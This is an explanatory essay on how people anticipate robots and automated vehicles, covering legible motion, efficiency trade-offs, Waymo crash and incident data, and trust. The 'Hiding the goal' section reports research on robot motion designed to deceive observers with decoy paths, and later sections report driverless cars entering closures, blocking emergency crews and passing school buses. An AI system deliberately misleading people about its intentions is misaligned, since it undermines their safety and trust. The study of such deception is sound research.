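Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, had two people at a time build towers of blocks in a square 3.5 metres across while a robot drove among them. Eighty people took part, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse. At both sites, the robot did more to avoid people than they did to avoid it. In Michigan, where the robot was a 25-kilogram Stretch, people on average moved slightly more toward a collision than away from one. In Toulouse, where it was a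 227-kilogram PR2, people did at least a little to avoid collisions. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the smaller robot was easier to ignore, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

That is a problem for robots that rely on people to cooperate. A robot that is very uncertain about where everyone will go may find no safe path and stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Mavrogiannis and colleagues explain in their survey that one practical remedy is to have the robot plan on the assumption that people will make room for it. Signaling a passing side also requires some cooperation, because the signal achieves little if the person doesn't take the other side.

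One of the five robots in the experiment ignored people completely. People changed speed least around it, and one commented that it "seemed more predictable". But in the corridor, people had moved most abruptly around the robot that stuck to the middle. This may be because people in an open square have room to plan a path around a robot that never changes course, while in a narrow corridor it's in their way. People still reported more discomfort with the robot that ignored them than with one that used a trained model to predict their movements.

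The Amazon workers had a similar view. Most of them first assumed that the robots couldn't take people into account, and said that in that case the robots should be dependable and the workers would adjust. They asked for the right of way only after the researchers told them that the robots might become smarter.

These workers also wanted to know where each robot was going. Destinations matter more here than in the corridor because a warehouse has junctions. A worker who knows a robot's destination can tell whether it will turn off before it reaches them. If it won't, they can choose another route well before anyone has to pick a side. Workers already do this with each other, and sometimes make a U-turn to avoid passing. One worker's solution was a sign on the back of each robot with the number of the drop-off point it was heading for.

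## When does legibility conflict with efficiency or other goals?

A robot can display a destination number on its back without losing any time, but legible motion usually has drawbacks. A reach curved to make its target clear is longer and a little less predictable than a straight one. It can bring the arm closer to other objects on the table, and the robot needs time to compute it. It also reveals the goal to anyone watching, including people who shouldn't know it.

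### The price of a bend

Planners often handle such costs by adding them up in a single objective, with a weight for each. A simple version looks for the path with the highest value of

Legibility − w × path length

where w is the price that engineers put on extra distance. In the example of the two cups, the bent path is 0.29 units longer than the straight one. For the observer with λ = 1, it raises the legibility score from 0.58 to 0.63, so it is worth taking only if w is below about 0.17. For the sharper observer, the score rises from 0.72 to 0.83, which justifies the bend up to a w of about 0.38. With w at 0.25, the robot would bend its reach for the sharper observer and go straight for the other one, who is less sure what it is doing. A weight that looks neutral can direct the help to the people who need it least.

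The predictability bound limits the cost C instead of penalizing it. The two approaches are closely related, since Dragan and Srinivasa show that a planner working at the limit is in effect raising legibility minus a multiple of C. But a limit rules out very strange motions that a penalty would allow if they improved legibility enough, so a limit is probably the better choice if strange motion alarms people.

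Jain, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization*, combined five terms in a planner for a robot arm working next to a person: distance from the person, visibility of the robot's hand, legibility, closeness to the arm's normal path, and smoothness. Some of these terms conflict. The distance term pushes the hand away from the person, while the visibility term draws it toward where the person is looking. In simulations with recorded human movements, the planner did consistently well across the researchers' measures, while each competing method did well only on a particular measure or in a particular scene.

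However, Jain and colleagues chose the weights by testing which performed best, and the best weights depend on how much a centimetre of clearance is worth compared with a slightly earlier guess. *Legibot* also adds legibility to a robot's ordinary costs with a weight that somebody has to pick. This choice is easier to understand if all the costs are in seconds.

### Whose time counts

Suppose a bend adds 0.4 seconds to each reach. In 30% of reaches the scene is ambiguous, and the bend saves a worker 1.0 second of waiting to see which part the robot will take. In the other 70% it saves nothing, because a straight reach is already clear. A robot that always bends its reach changes the total time per reach by

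0.3 × 1.0 − 0.4 = −0.1 seconds

which is a loss. If it bends only when the scene is ambiguous, the result is a gain:

0.3 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.18 seconds

Over 600 reaches, the first robot wastes a minute and the second saves nearly two. Both sums treat a second of the robot's time as worth a second of the worker's. Other ways of counting give different answers:

| Time that counts | Always bend | Bend only when ambiguous |
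|---|---|---|
| Robot's only | −0.40 s | −0.12 s |
| Worker's only | +0.30 s | +0.30 s |
| Both equally | −0.10 s | +0.18 s |

In this example, bending the robot's path only in ambiguous scenes is never worse than always bending it, so that part of the conflict has a technical solution. Whether to bend the path at all depends on whose time the firm counts. A firm that looks only at the robot's output will never want legible motion. A firm that also counts the worker's time benefits from bending in ambiguous scenes if a second of the worker's time is worth more than 0.4 seconds of the robot's.

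In the corridor experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the robots that signalled a passing side did more of the work of avoiding a collision than the one with no legibility term. A delivery company might see that extra work as wasted, since it pays for its robots and workers but not for pedestrians' time, though the person coming the other way would probably see it as fair.

The result also depends on the numbers chosen. The 7% detour in the two-cup example would add only 0.14 seconds to a two-second reach, so even a robot that always bends would produce a net gain of 0.16 seconds. But the saving of 1.0 second may be too high. In the tea task of Dragan and colleagues, people recognised the robot's goal earlier but didn't finish the order significantly sooner. And if the worker has to wait for the robot to hand over the part, the extra 0.4 seconds delays them both, and the gain from selective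 bending shrinks from 0.18 seconds to 0.06.

A robot that bends its path only when needed has to detect ambiguous scenes. It can score the straight path for legibility first and bend only if the score is low. Yammanuru and colleagues describe a similar navigation method, by Bastarache and colleagues, that gives legibility more weight in ambiguous situations and efficiency more weight otherwise.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* gives engineers a setting that ranges from −1 (most ambiguous motion) through 0 (most predictable) to 1 (most legible). In simulated reaching tasks, the robot's paths changed smoothly as the setting changed. The researchers suggest high legibility for cooperative work and more efficiency when time is short, but someone still has to decide which priority suits a given job.

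### Obstacles, middle cups and long plans

If a robot is reaching for the right-hand cup of two and a vase stands further to the right, swinging its arm out to the right makes the goal clearer but brings the arm closer to the vase. Dragan and Srinivasa tested a case like this with a cost function that penalised closeness to obstacles. The longer their planner optimised for legibility, the closer the path came to the obstacle.

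An observer can easily mistake legible motion for careful motion. When a robot reaching for one of two cups swings away from the other, it looks as if it is trying not to knock that cup over, but the planner adds the swing only because the other cup is also a possible goal. The planner will move the robot closer to a vase to get it further from that cup.

The remedy is to stop trading clearance against other goals. In later work, Dragan, Srinivasa and Rachel Holladay set a firm limit on a path's obstacle penalty, however much another path would improve the main score. For a vase, an engineer can work out the limit from how accurately the arm moves. But if the obstacle is a person, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable for the sake of clearer motion, and ideally the person at risk has a say.

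Bending the path doesn't help when the robot is reaching for a middle cup. If a third cup is at (0, 4), halfway between the other two, and the robot reaches straight for it, the sharper observer gives that cup a probability of 0.37 after a quarter of the path, which is barely better than guessing among three. The probability rises to 0.44 halfway and 0.62 after three quarters. If the hand swings out to (1, 1) instead, the middle cup's probability falls to 0.23 and the right-hand cup's rises to 0.71.

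A light or a spoken word would make the robot's goal clearer here than any path could. If the robot needs all three cups, it could also take the outer two first, so that the last reach is unambiguous. Dragan and Srinivasa also mention the possibility of grasping the same object differently, for example from the side when the goal needs to be clear and closer to the front when it doesn't.

A robot can make its goal clear without losing efficiency by choosing the order of its steps. Suppose people know that a kitchen robot makes either tea or coffee, and it is about to make tea. If it boils the water first, nobody can tell which drink it is making. If it fetches the tea bags first, the goal is obvious, and the plan is the same length.

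*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) scores each possible goal by dividing the cost of the best plan for it by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. If making coffee takes five steps and a robot starts by fetching tea bags, the best coffee plan that includes this needless step takes six, so coffee scores 5/6. Tea scores 1 because its best plan already includes fetching tea bags. In the paper's benchmarks, more legible plans were generally less efficient, but the possible gain in legibility varied with the kind of task. One likely reason is that only some tasks can start in several equally good ways.

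Planning with the same method also takes a lot of computation. It needs two optimal plans for every goal the observer might consider, so scoring one sequence of actions at a table with 20 objects requires 40 plans, though the robot can reuse the 20 that don't depend on the actions. Yammanuru and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of improvement with 100 random variations in each, or 100,000 trial trajectories, to get a single path before the robot moved. An arm that stopped for half a second to work out its bend would lose more time than the bend itself takes. This is mostly an engineering problem, and faster computers and rougher approximations should reduce it.

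### Two people watching the same arm

A path can be clear to one person and puzzling to another. Suppose a supervisor has just told the robot which cup to pick up, but a co-worker doesn't know which one it is reaching for. The swing to the right helps the co-worker tell. But the supervisor is watching for mistakes, and a reach that starts in a slightly odd direction looks like one. The conflict mostly disappears if the supervisor knows that the robot swings out when two objects are close together, so training supervisors is part of the answer.

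When people see the robot from different places, as customers in a restaurant do, a path tailored to one person can be harder for others to read. Even with a single observer, exaggerating the path more can make it less legible. In one of the layouts that Yammanuru and colleagues simulated, the path that was most legible to someone who could see everything went out of the observer's view, so the observer would have learned more from the straight path.

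A planner can maximise the sum of several observers' legibility scores, but that total can be high even when three people understand the robot perfectly and a fourth has no idea what it is doing. It could instead maximise the lowest score, which would make the robot somewhat less legible to the others. The better rule depends on what happens to the person who misunderstands. If a restaurant customer briefly thinks the soup a robot is carrying is theirs, little harm is done, so the total is a reasonable guide. Next to a heavy robot arm, the person who understands least is the most likely to put a hand in the wrong place, which is a strong reason to maximise the lowest score.

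### When an improvement breaks a habit

People learn to predict how a machine moves, and an engineer who improves the motion may make that learning useless. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa measured this learning by asking 25 people to imagine how the robot HERB would reach for a bottle, then pick from three videos the reach they had expected. People picked HERB's actual motion 62% of the time before training and 77% of the time after watching it reach for bottles in 13 places. They did not improve on bottles at the edges of the table, which were not among the examples.

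Another group watched HERB move in a less natural way, using its shoulder more and its wrist less. Their accuracy rose from 34%, about what guessing would give, to only 48%. When the choices included the more natural reach, slightly more people still picked it than the motion they had studied. People who saw 21 examples did no better than those who saw 13, and those who saw 29 did somewhat worse.

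An engineer might well make a change like this one by slightly adjusting the weights, for example to reduce wear on a wrist joint. But the change could undo everything the people next to the arm had learned and leave them with a motion that is harder to learn. Dragan and Srinivasa did not switch anybody from one motion to the other, so the size of that loss is unknown.

Safety may also be a concern. The researchers also asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could without its arm hitting them. After watching the arm move, people stood 19 centimetres closer than before, and half of them were then too close. On average they were surprisingly good at judging the safe distance for the motion they had seen, but if an update made the elbow swing wider, that distance would no longer be safe.

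The same problem arises with AI systems that give advice. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that people learn over many interactions when to trust such a system, and that updates should stay compatible with what they have learned. One method penalises an updated system for mistakes that the old version didn't make. But according to *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), the more compatible an update has to be, the less accurate it is. A robot's planner could include a similar penalty for departing from the robot's old paths. Jain and colleagues already use a term of this form to keep an arm near its normal path.

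Whether an update is worth the disruption depends partly on how long it stays in use. Suppose a new motion saves 0.2 seconds per reach, but the worker loses 0.5 seconds on each of the first 200 reaches while getting used to it. That loss adds up to 100 seconds, so the update breaks even after 500 reaches. If the company changes the motion again after 400, the worker has lost time overall. Fewer and larger updates would help, and so would keeping the visible motion the same while improving the software behind it.

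Training can help too, but *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) argues that repetition isn't enough and that people also need contrasting examples. If an update changes how a robot reaches, this might mean showing workers the old and new motions side by side.

A company can't train everyone who shares the pavement with its delivery robots each time an update changes how the robots behave. If an update fixes a dangerous fault, the company should release it at once, whatever habits it breaks. If an update only makes deliveries a little faster, the company shouldn't be the only one to decide, because it gets the benefit while the neighbours have to do the relearning.

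### Hiding the goal

Sometimes people have a reason to make a machine's motion less clear. If a robot carrying medicine is obviously heading for a certain hospital room, everyone in the corridor can learn something about the patient. A warehouse owner may not want visitors to see from the robots' motion where the most valuable goods are kept. People can also take advantage of a machine they can read, as when a driver cuts in front of a car that is sure to give way.

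Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, made a robot's motion deceptive by having the planner lower the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal. The planner can exaggerate a move toward a decoy, keep all the goals about equally likely, or switch between them. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes whole plans that keep several goals plausible at once.

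A robot can hide its goal until late with a path no longer than one that reveals it early. On its way to cup B, the hand can go straight up the middle to (0, 3) and then turn right. For the first two thirds of this path, the observer gives each cup a probability of 0.5. The path is 4.41 units long, the same as the bent path through (1, 1) that reveals the goal early, and 7% longer than the direct path.

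In the experiments by Dragan and colleagues, the decoy was the most deceptive of the three strategies. It makes people confident in the wrong goal, while the middle path should only leave them unsure, though a surprising number of people were certain it was heading for one side. Later planners deceive people for longer. In the user studies of *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), people still guessed wrong halfway along the paths from the two better methods, while paths from the 2015 method revealed the goal after about a quarter of their length.

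Deceiving people can make them trust a robot less. Twelve people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles a robot arm would take and grab it first. After two honest rounds, the arm deceived them. They then rated it as a better opponent but less trustworthy, even though it had broken no rules. Five of the 12 didn't think the robot had meant to deceive them, and some of these thought the arm had to move that way. A robot can therefore mislead people without anyone noticing, and it can do so by accident. It can help prevent this by calculating whether an ordinary detour happens to look like a reach for something else.

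Decoys also become less effective with repetition. When 51 people watched a dot move deceptively six times, the decoy path fooled everyone who saw it in the first round, but by the sixth round the ambiguous path worked significantly better. With two goals, anyone who realises that the robot always points to the wrong one can pick the other. Mixing decoys with honest, legible motion produced the most wrong answers overall. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) addresses the same problem. Repeated deception is also a problem for honest robots, because a clear signal is useful only if people believe it, and someone whom one robot has fooled several times may well start to doubt the next one.

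The hospital robot can avoid most of the conflict between openness and privacy by signaling clearly which side it will pass on while taking a route that would suit several rooms. People in the corridor need to know the side but not the destination. A decoy route is riskier than an ambiguous one, because a person who is sure that the robot will turn left may step to the right, into its path.

Yammanuru and colleagues considered a harder case, in which the robot should reveal its goal to some observers and hide it from others. Each observer gets a weight between 1 (fully reveal) and −1 (fully hide). In their simulations, when the robot could avoid the area visible to the unwanted observer, that observer saw nothing and the friendly observer's legibility score rose from 0.44 on a straight path to 0.54. But when the unwanted observer could see everything the friendly one saw, the friendly observer's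 score fell from 0.43 on a straight path to 0.39, even though the friendly observer's weight was four times as large as the other's. When both observers see the same motion, the robot can't use it to inform only one of them, so a private message to the friendly observer would work better.

This leaves open which people a robot should be allowed to mislead by giving legibility a negative weight. A robot that feints in football is easy to accept because everyone expects it. Dragan and colleagues also mention physical therapy, in which a machine might trick patients into using more force than they realize. The patients may recover faster, but telling them about the trick each time would presumably spoil it. A clinic could ask them at the start whether they mind being misled occasionally.

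## What happens on the road when people cannot anticipate automated vehicles?

Driverless taxis move among far more strangers than any laboratory robot, and US regulators require their operators to report crashes. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in US cities with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. It puts the reduction at 95% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 93% for those that injured pedestrians.

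These are a company's own figures, but outside researchers got a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Part of that gap exists because about half the Waymo cars in the crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. But the cars were also in 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

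This record is reassuring if anticipation matters only because it prevents harm. But the 82% figure leaves out some harm, because Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. If a Waymo stops for no visible reason and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, that crash isn't counted. Police records of human drivers' crashes leave out such cases too, so the comparison is fair, but it misses a kind of crash that surprising behaviour would likely cause.

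### Stalled cars, close calls and ambulances

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation published in June 2026 and based on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. CNN found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, got in the way of emergency crews or drove into flooded streets. San Francisco residents described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs.

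Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, since even a thousand of them would be one for every 270,000 miles. But most close calls are never recorded, and nobody counts them for human drivers either, so the two rates can't be compared. Arizona lawmakers proposed a bill requiring companies to report near misses, but it failed.

In a July 2026 letter to developers, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. Some had driven straight into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and some had not responded to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The consequences vary. After a Waymo blocked an ambulance crew on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, an official said the obstruction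 made no significant difference to patient care, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

When a driverless car stalls, the driver behind doesn't know whether to wait or go round. A human driver in a stalled car can wave people past. Driverless cars can also stall together, because they run the same software. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (2026) reports that people had to move more than 60 Waymos out of the way after a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025.

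People inside the cars can also fail to anticipate what the cars will do. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), a machine-written summary in an incident database, lists injuries to test drivers and safety operators from sudden braking. It gives no numbers, but their job is to watch the car, so they should be better than most at predicting what it will do.

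### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after 13 of them drove into closed construction areas. The company told NHTSA that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs", as quoted in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo recalled the software and later returned to the freeways. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

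Six days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until the company corrects the problems.

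A video of a Waymo trying to get past the police during a traffic break had also drawn attention. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that people ahead can clear debris or deal with an accident. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first one after moving to California confused him, but he still slowed down and stayed behind the police.

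This motion was legible but unpredictable, in the terms Dragan and Srinivasa use for robot arms. Anybody watching could see that the car was trying to overtake. But everyone on the road expected drivers to stay back, and someone picking up debris half a mile ahead would have been relying on that. Clearer motion would have given that person a slightly earlier warning at best. The car needed to recognise the situation, and the same is true of the closed lanes.

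On 20 November Waymo issued another recall, a software update to how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Hogan thinks these failures are related because driving is partly social, and people coordinate with nods and waves when the normal rules stop applying. A car that follows the written rules perfectly will surprise people at those moments.

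### Do other drivers hit automated cars from behind?

If people can't tell when an automated car is going to brake, the drivers behind should run into it more often. Crash data seem at first to support this. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's data on 1,437 reported crashes of light automated vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025. In 446 of them, one vehicle rear-ended another, and in 97% of those the automated vehicle was in front.

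That percentage is much less damning than it looks, because it also depends on how rarely automated cars hit anyone else. When two human drivers have a rear-end crash, one of them is in front and one behind, so each role comes up equally often. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 0.43 per million miles for each. Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead only 0.04 times per million miles. Suppose other drivers hit such a car from behind exactly as often as they hit human drivers. It would then be the one in front in

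0.43 / (0.43 + 0.04) ≈ 91%

of its rear-end crashes. A car that never hit anybody would be in front in 100% of them, however smoothly it braked.

The rate per mile is a better test. Other vehicles hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind 0.26 times per million miles, which is 40% less often than they hit human drivers. This estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. The data are therefore consistent with no difference, but not with a much higher rate.

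Waymo's newer figures cover more miles but don't show whether the Waymo car hit the other vehicle or was hit. Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 169. That 48% reduction is the smallest statistically significant reduction for any type of injury crash. Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

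There are two possible explanations for this, and both could be true. The cars may avoid almost every crash they can, which would leave mainly the crashes that other people cause. Or they may brake in ways that other drivers don't expect, and would have even fewer of these crashes if they didn't.

The circumstances of most of the crashes favour the first reading. In Wiacek's data, 78% of the cars without a safety driver were stopped when another vehicle hit them, and only 9% were slowing down. Some had plainly done nothing odd. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes an empty Waymo waiting in a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla hit the line at 98 miles per hour, killing someone in another car and pushing that car into the Waymo. But a car counts as stopped whether it has waited a minute at a light or halted a second ago in the middle of an empty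 block.

Figures for other types of crash need the same caution. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, reports from the same data that the other vehicle hit the automated one in 94% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. But in two of her examples, a Waymo-style taxi had pulled up at the kerb and its passenger opened a door into a passing car. The taxi counts as the struck vehicle, but the driver who hit the door might well say that nobody could have anticipated it opening.

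The comparison with human drivers also has weaknesses. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the two groups probably drove on different mixes of streets. Other drivers may also keep further back from a car covered in sensors. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often people run into other companies' cars.

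Surprise probably causes some crashes. In earlier letters to Waymo, NHTSA described "unexpected driving behaviors" that might raise the risk of a crash, according to the Phoenix television station ABC15. The letters also mentioned collisions with clearly visible objects, which seem to fit poor perception better than motion that other people misread. Researchers can't determine how much surprise matters from crash totals. They would have to check whether each stop had a reason that the driver behind could see, which is close to the question about sudden movements in the proposed extension of ISO 26262.

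### Who goes first at an all-way stop

Encounters that don't end in a crash are much more common than crashes and show more directly how people respond. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues studied about 2,600 of them in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), at intersections where every approach has a stop sign. No road has priority there, so drivers have to work out who goes first. The recordings came from automated cars run by Waymo in six cities and by the ride-hailing company Lyft in Palo Alto. They also included encounters between human drivers, which served as the baseline.

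For each encounter, the researchers calculated how hard the second vehicle would have had to brake to stop before the point where the two paths met. At speed v and distance d from that point, the required deceleration is

v² / 2d

so a car moving at 5 metres per second and 18 metres away needs 25/36, or about 0.69 m/s². They took the highest value reached before the first vehicle had passed. The averages, in m/s², were:

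| Order of passing | Waymo data, crossing | Waymo data, merging | Lyft data, crossing | Lyft data, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human first, human second | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Human first, automated second | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Automated first, human second | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that human drivers make Lyft's cars brake harder, while they treat Waymo's much as they treat each other. Lyft's cars did have to brake harder than Waymo's. But compared with human drivers in the same recordings, Lyft's cars had to brake slightly harder when paths crossed and slightly less hard when paths merged, and neither difference in averages was significant.

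The bottom row is more striking. For both companies, people who went after an automated car needed to brake between 30% and 53% harder than people who went after another human. Even the highest figure is gentle braking, a loss of about 3 kilometres per hour each second, so these were not emergencies. But the consistent difference suggests that something about the automated cars made people adjust late.

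Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers weren't sure whether the automated car was yielding or going, and so delayed slowing down. That is plausible, but nobody asked the drivers. Lyft's cars also started more gently than human drivers, and a car that starts slowly takes longer to clear the intersection, which alone may make the next driver brake more. Other drivers might also have kept their speed up because they expected the automated car to give way.

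There is some evidence for that last possibility. The researchers estimated at each moment which vehicle would arrive first if neither changed speed. Human drivers who were due to arrive second went first more often with Lyft's cars than with Waymo's. However, the contrast between the companies is weaker than it appears from the significance tests. The tests measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the pattern differed between encounters where the automated car went first and those where the human did. The differences were 0.18 and 0.25 for Lyft, which were significant, and 0.13 and 0.15 for Waymo, which were not.

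The counts of who went first are consistent with this. Waymo's cars went first in 284 of their 474 encounters with human drivers (60%), and Lyft's in 213 of 496 (43%). When Lyft's cars went second and the paths crossed, they reached the meeting point 7.4 seconds after the human driver had left it, compared with 4.7 seconds for a human in the same position. Some of these differences may arise because the two companies drove in different places and because a car that arrives later should go later.

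### A car that always gives way

Why people might take advantage of a cautious car is easiest to see as a small game. A human driver and a driverless car reach a junction together, and each can go or wait. If only one goes, the other loses 3 seconds. If both wait, each loses 5 seconds while they sort it out. If both go, they have to brake hard, and the driver finds that as bad as losing a whole minute. The driver's costs in seconds are:

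| | Car waits | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | 0 | 60 |
| Driver waits | 5 | 3 |

Let p be the probability that the car waits. A driver who goes loses 60(1 − p) seconds on average, and a driver who waits loses 5p + 3(1 − p) seconds. Going is better when p is above about 0.92.

When a driver meets another human who might wait half the time, going first loses the driver 30 seconds on average and waiting loses 4, so a sensible driver waits. If the other car is automated and always waits, the driver loses no time by going first. A driver who knows this goes first every time, and the automated car loses 3 seconds at every junction where it meets such a driver.

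Timid human drivers mostly escape this treatment because other road users don't know they are timid. A robotaxi is easy to recognize by the sensors on its roof and, often, the company name on its door, and every car in the fleet drives the same way. People who have met one therefore know what to expect from the rest, which makes the cars easy to deal with but also easy to exploit.

Not all drivers will take advantage of automated vehicles. Rahmani and colleagues cite an experiment in the Netherlands which found that drivers could exploit these vehicles by merging abruptly in front of them. In another study they cite, aggressive drivers were more inclined to take advantage. In a third, only people who believed in the technology followed automated cars more closely.

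Losing a few seconds at each junction is a minor drawback for a company whose cars injure far fewer people, and the passengers may not even notice. The bigger worry is that drivers who get used to cutting in front of cars that wait 99% of the time may try it on another company's car that waits only 80% of the time. In the example, going would then lose the driver 12 seconds on average, against 4.6 for waiting. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that some standardisation across manufacturers could help, though they leave open what the standard behaviour should be.

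### More assertive driving

The obvious remedy is for the car to wait less often. In the game, waiting 90% of the time instead of always would be enough. The driver would then lose an average of 6 seconds by going and 4.8 by waiting, so waiting would be the better choice.

But if the car picks that 10% at random, this protects it by making it harder to predict. When drivers go anyway, out of habit or impatience, the car will keep coming at them one time in ten.

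A car can be just as assertive without being random. Suppose it waits whenever the other vehicle reaches the junction first and goes whenever it arrives first itself. Averaged over all junctions, it might wait only half the time, but a driver who saw which vehicle arrived first would know what it was going to do. Predictability depends on whether p is close to 0 or 1 in the situation the driver can see. Assertive driving therefore makes a car more predictable if it follows a rule that other people know and can apply, and less predictable otherwise.

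It is harder when two road users arrive at nearly the same time, because each may believe it arrived first. The car then has to show what it is doing through its motion. A prompt start probably helps more than a slow creep, which could be the beginning of a turn or hesitation, so a more assertive car can be more legible. A display on the outside of the car might also help, if people notice and believe it.

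The intersection data are only a rough check on whether more assertive automated vehicles confuse people less, since Waymo's cars drove more like humans than Lyft's did in several ways besides assertiveness. Compared with the human baseline in the same recordings, drivers who crossed after a Waymo braked 30% harder, and those who crossed after a Lyft car braked 44% harder. For merges, the increases were 53% for Waymo and 44% for Lyft. Waymo's more assertive fleet lost its turn less often, but it's not clear that it confused people any less.

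A safe car can also be only so assertive, because it has to brake if another driver pulls out in front of it. Drivers who have worked this out can pull out and rely on the car to stop. If the car follows a clear rule, that should be enough to deter most people, who would rather not test it. Determined drivers will still pull out, as they do in front of human drivers.

For a pedestrian, though, a mistake might be as bad as losing 6,000 seconds, or worse. With that number in the table, stepping out makes sense only if the car waits more than 99.9% of the time. A car that failed to yield once in a thousand crossings would be enough to keep a careful pedestrian on the kerb, even at a crosswalk where they have the right of way. Assertive driving would be far too effective at deterring pedestrians, who have the most to lose from a mistake.

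So a car should yield to pedestrians even if some take advantage of this and delay it. It should also stop for school buses despite the delay, because a child may step into the road expecting traffic to stop. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed school buses.

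## Do people trust and correct a readable robot more appropriately?

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a driverless car is relying on it to stop. Whether that is wise depends on how reliably the car stops, which she may overestimate or underestimate. Her trust is well calibrated if she relies on the car about as much as its trustworthiness in that situation warrants.

In a 2004 paper on trust in automation, Lee and See added two finer distinctions, resolution and specificity, which Pagliarani and colleagues illustrate with a robot that picks things up. Someone whose trust has poor resolution trusts the robot equally whether it succeeds 60% or 90% of the time. Someone whose trust has poor specificity sees the robot pick things up reliably and assumes it will also hand them over safely.

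More trust in a robot helps when people underestimate it. If they expect it to succeed 60% of the time and it succeeds 90% of the time, they waste effort watching it. More trust does harm when people already overestimate the robot. The people who filled tea orders with Dragan and colleagues' robot gave its legible motion slightly higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant. Even a large difference wouldn't have shown that they trusted the robot more appropriately.

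People's ratings of a robot also don't always match how they act around it. Pagliarani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy. The paper recommends paying more attention to people's behaviour, such as how often they monitor a robot or step in.

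### Two effects of clear motion

Readable motion can help people calibrate their trust in a robot by exposing its mistakes early, as in the example of the technician and the beaker. Someone who sees several wrong reaches learns that the robot is unreliable. But smooth, clear motion can also make a robot look competent, and people may assume that it is doing the right thing.

Both effects can happen at once. Suppose a supervisor watches 80% of a robot's reaches. When the robot reaches straight for the wrong part and she is watching, she notices in time half the time, so she prevents 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of its mistakes. If legible motion lets her notice 90% of the mistakes she watches, she prevents 72%. But if legible motion also reassures her so much that she watches only 40% of the reaches, she prevents 36%. She prevents fewer mistakes than she did with straight reaches if she watches less than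 about 44% of the legible ones.

Watching a robot less is sometimes reasonable. If it picks the wrong part once in 10,000 reaches, a worker can probably put her attention to better use elsewhere. But although a legible reach shows her which part the robot is going for, she can learn almost nothing from a single reach about how often it goes for the right one.

### Following an unreliable robot in a fire

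For the 2016 paper *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they asked 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room and fill in a survey there. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

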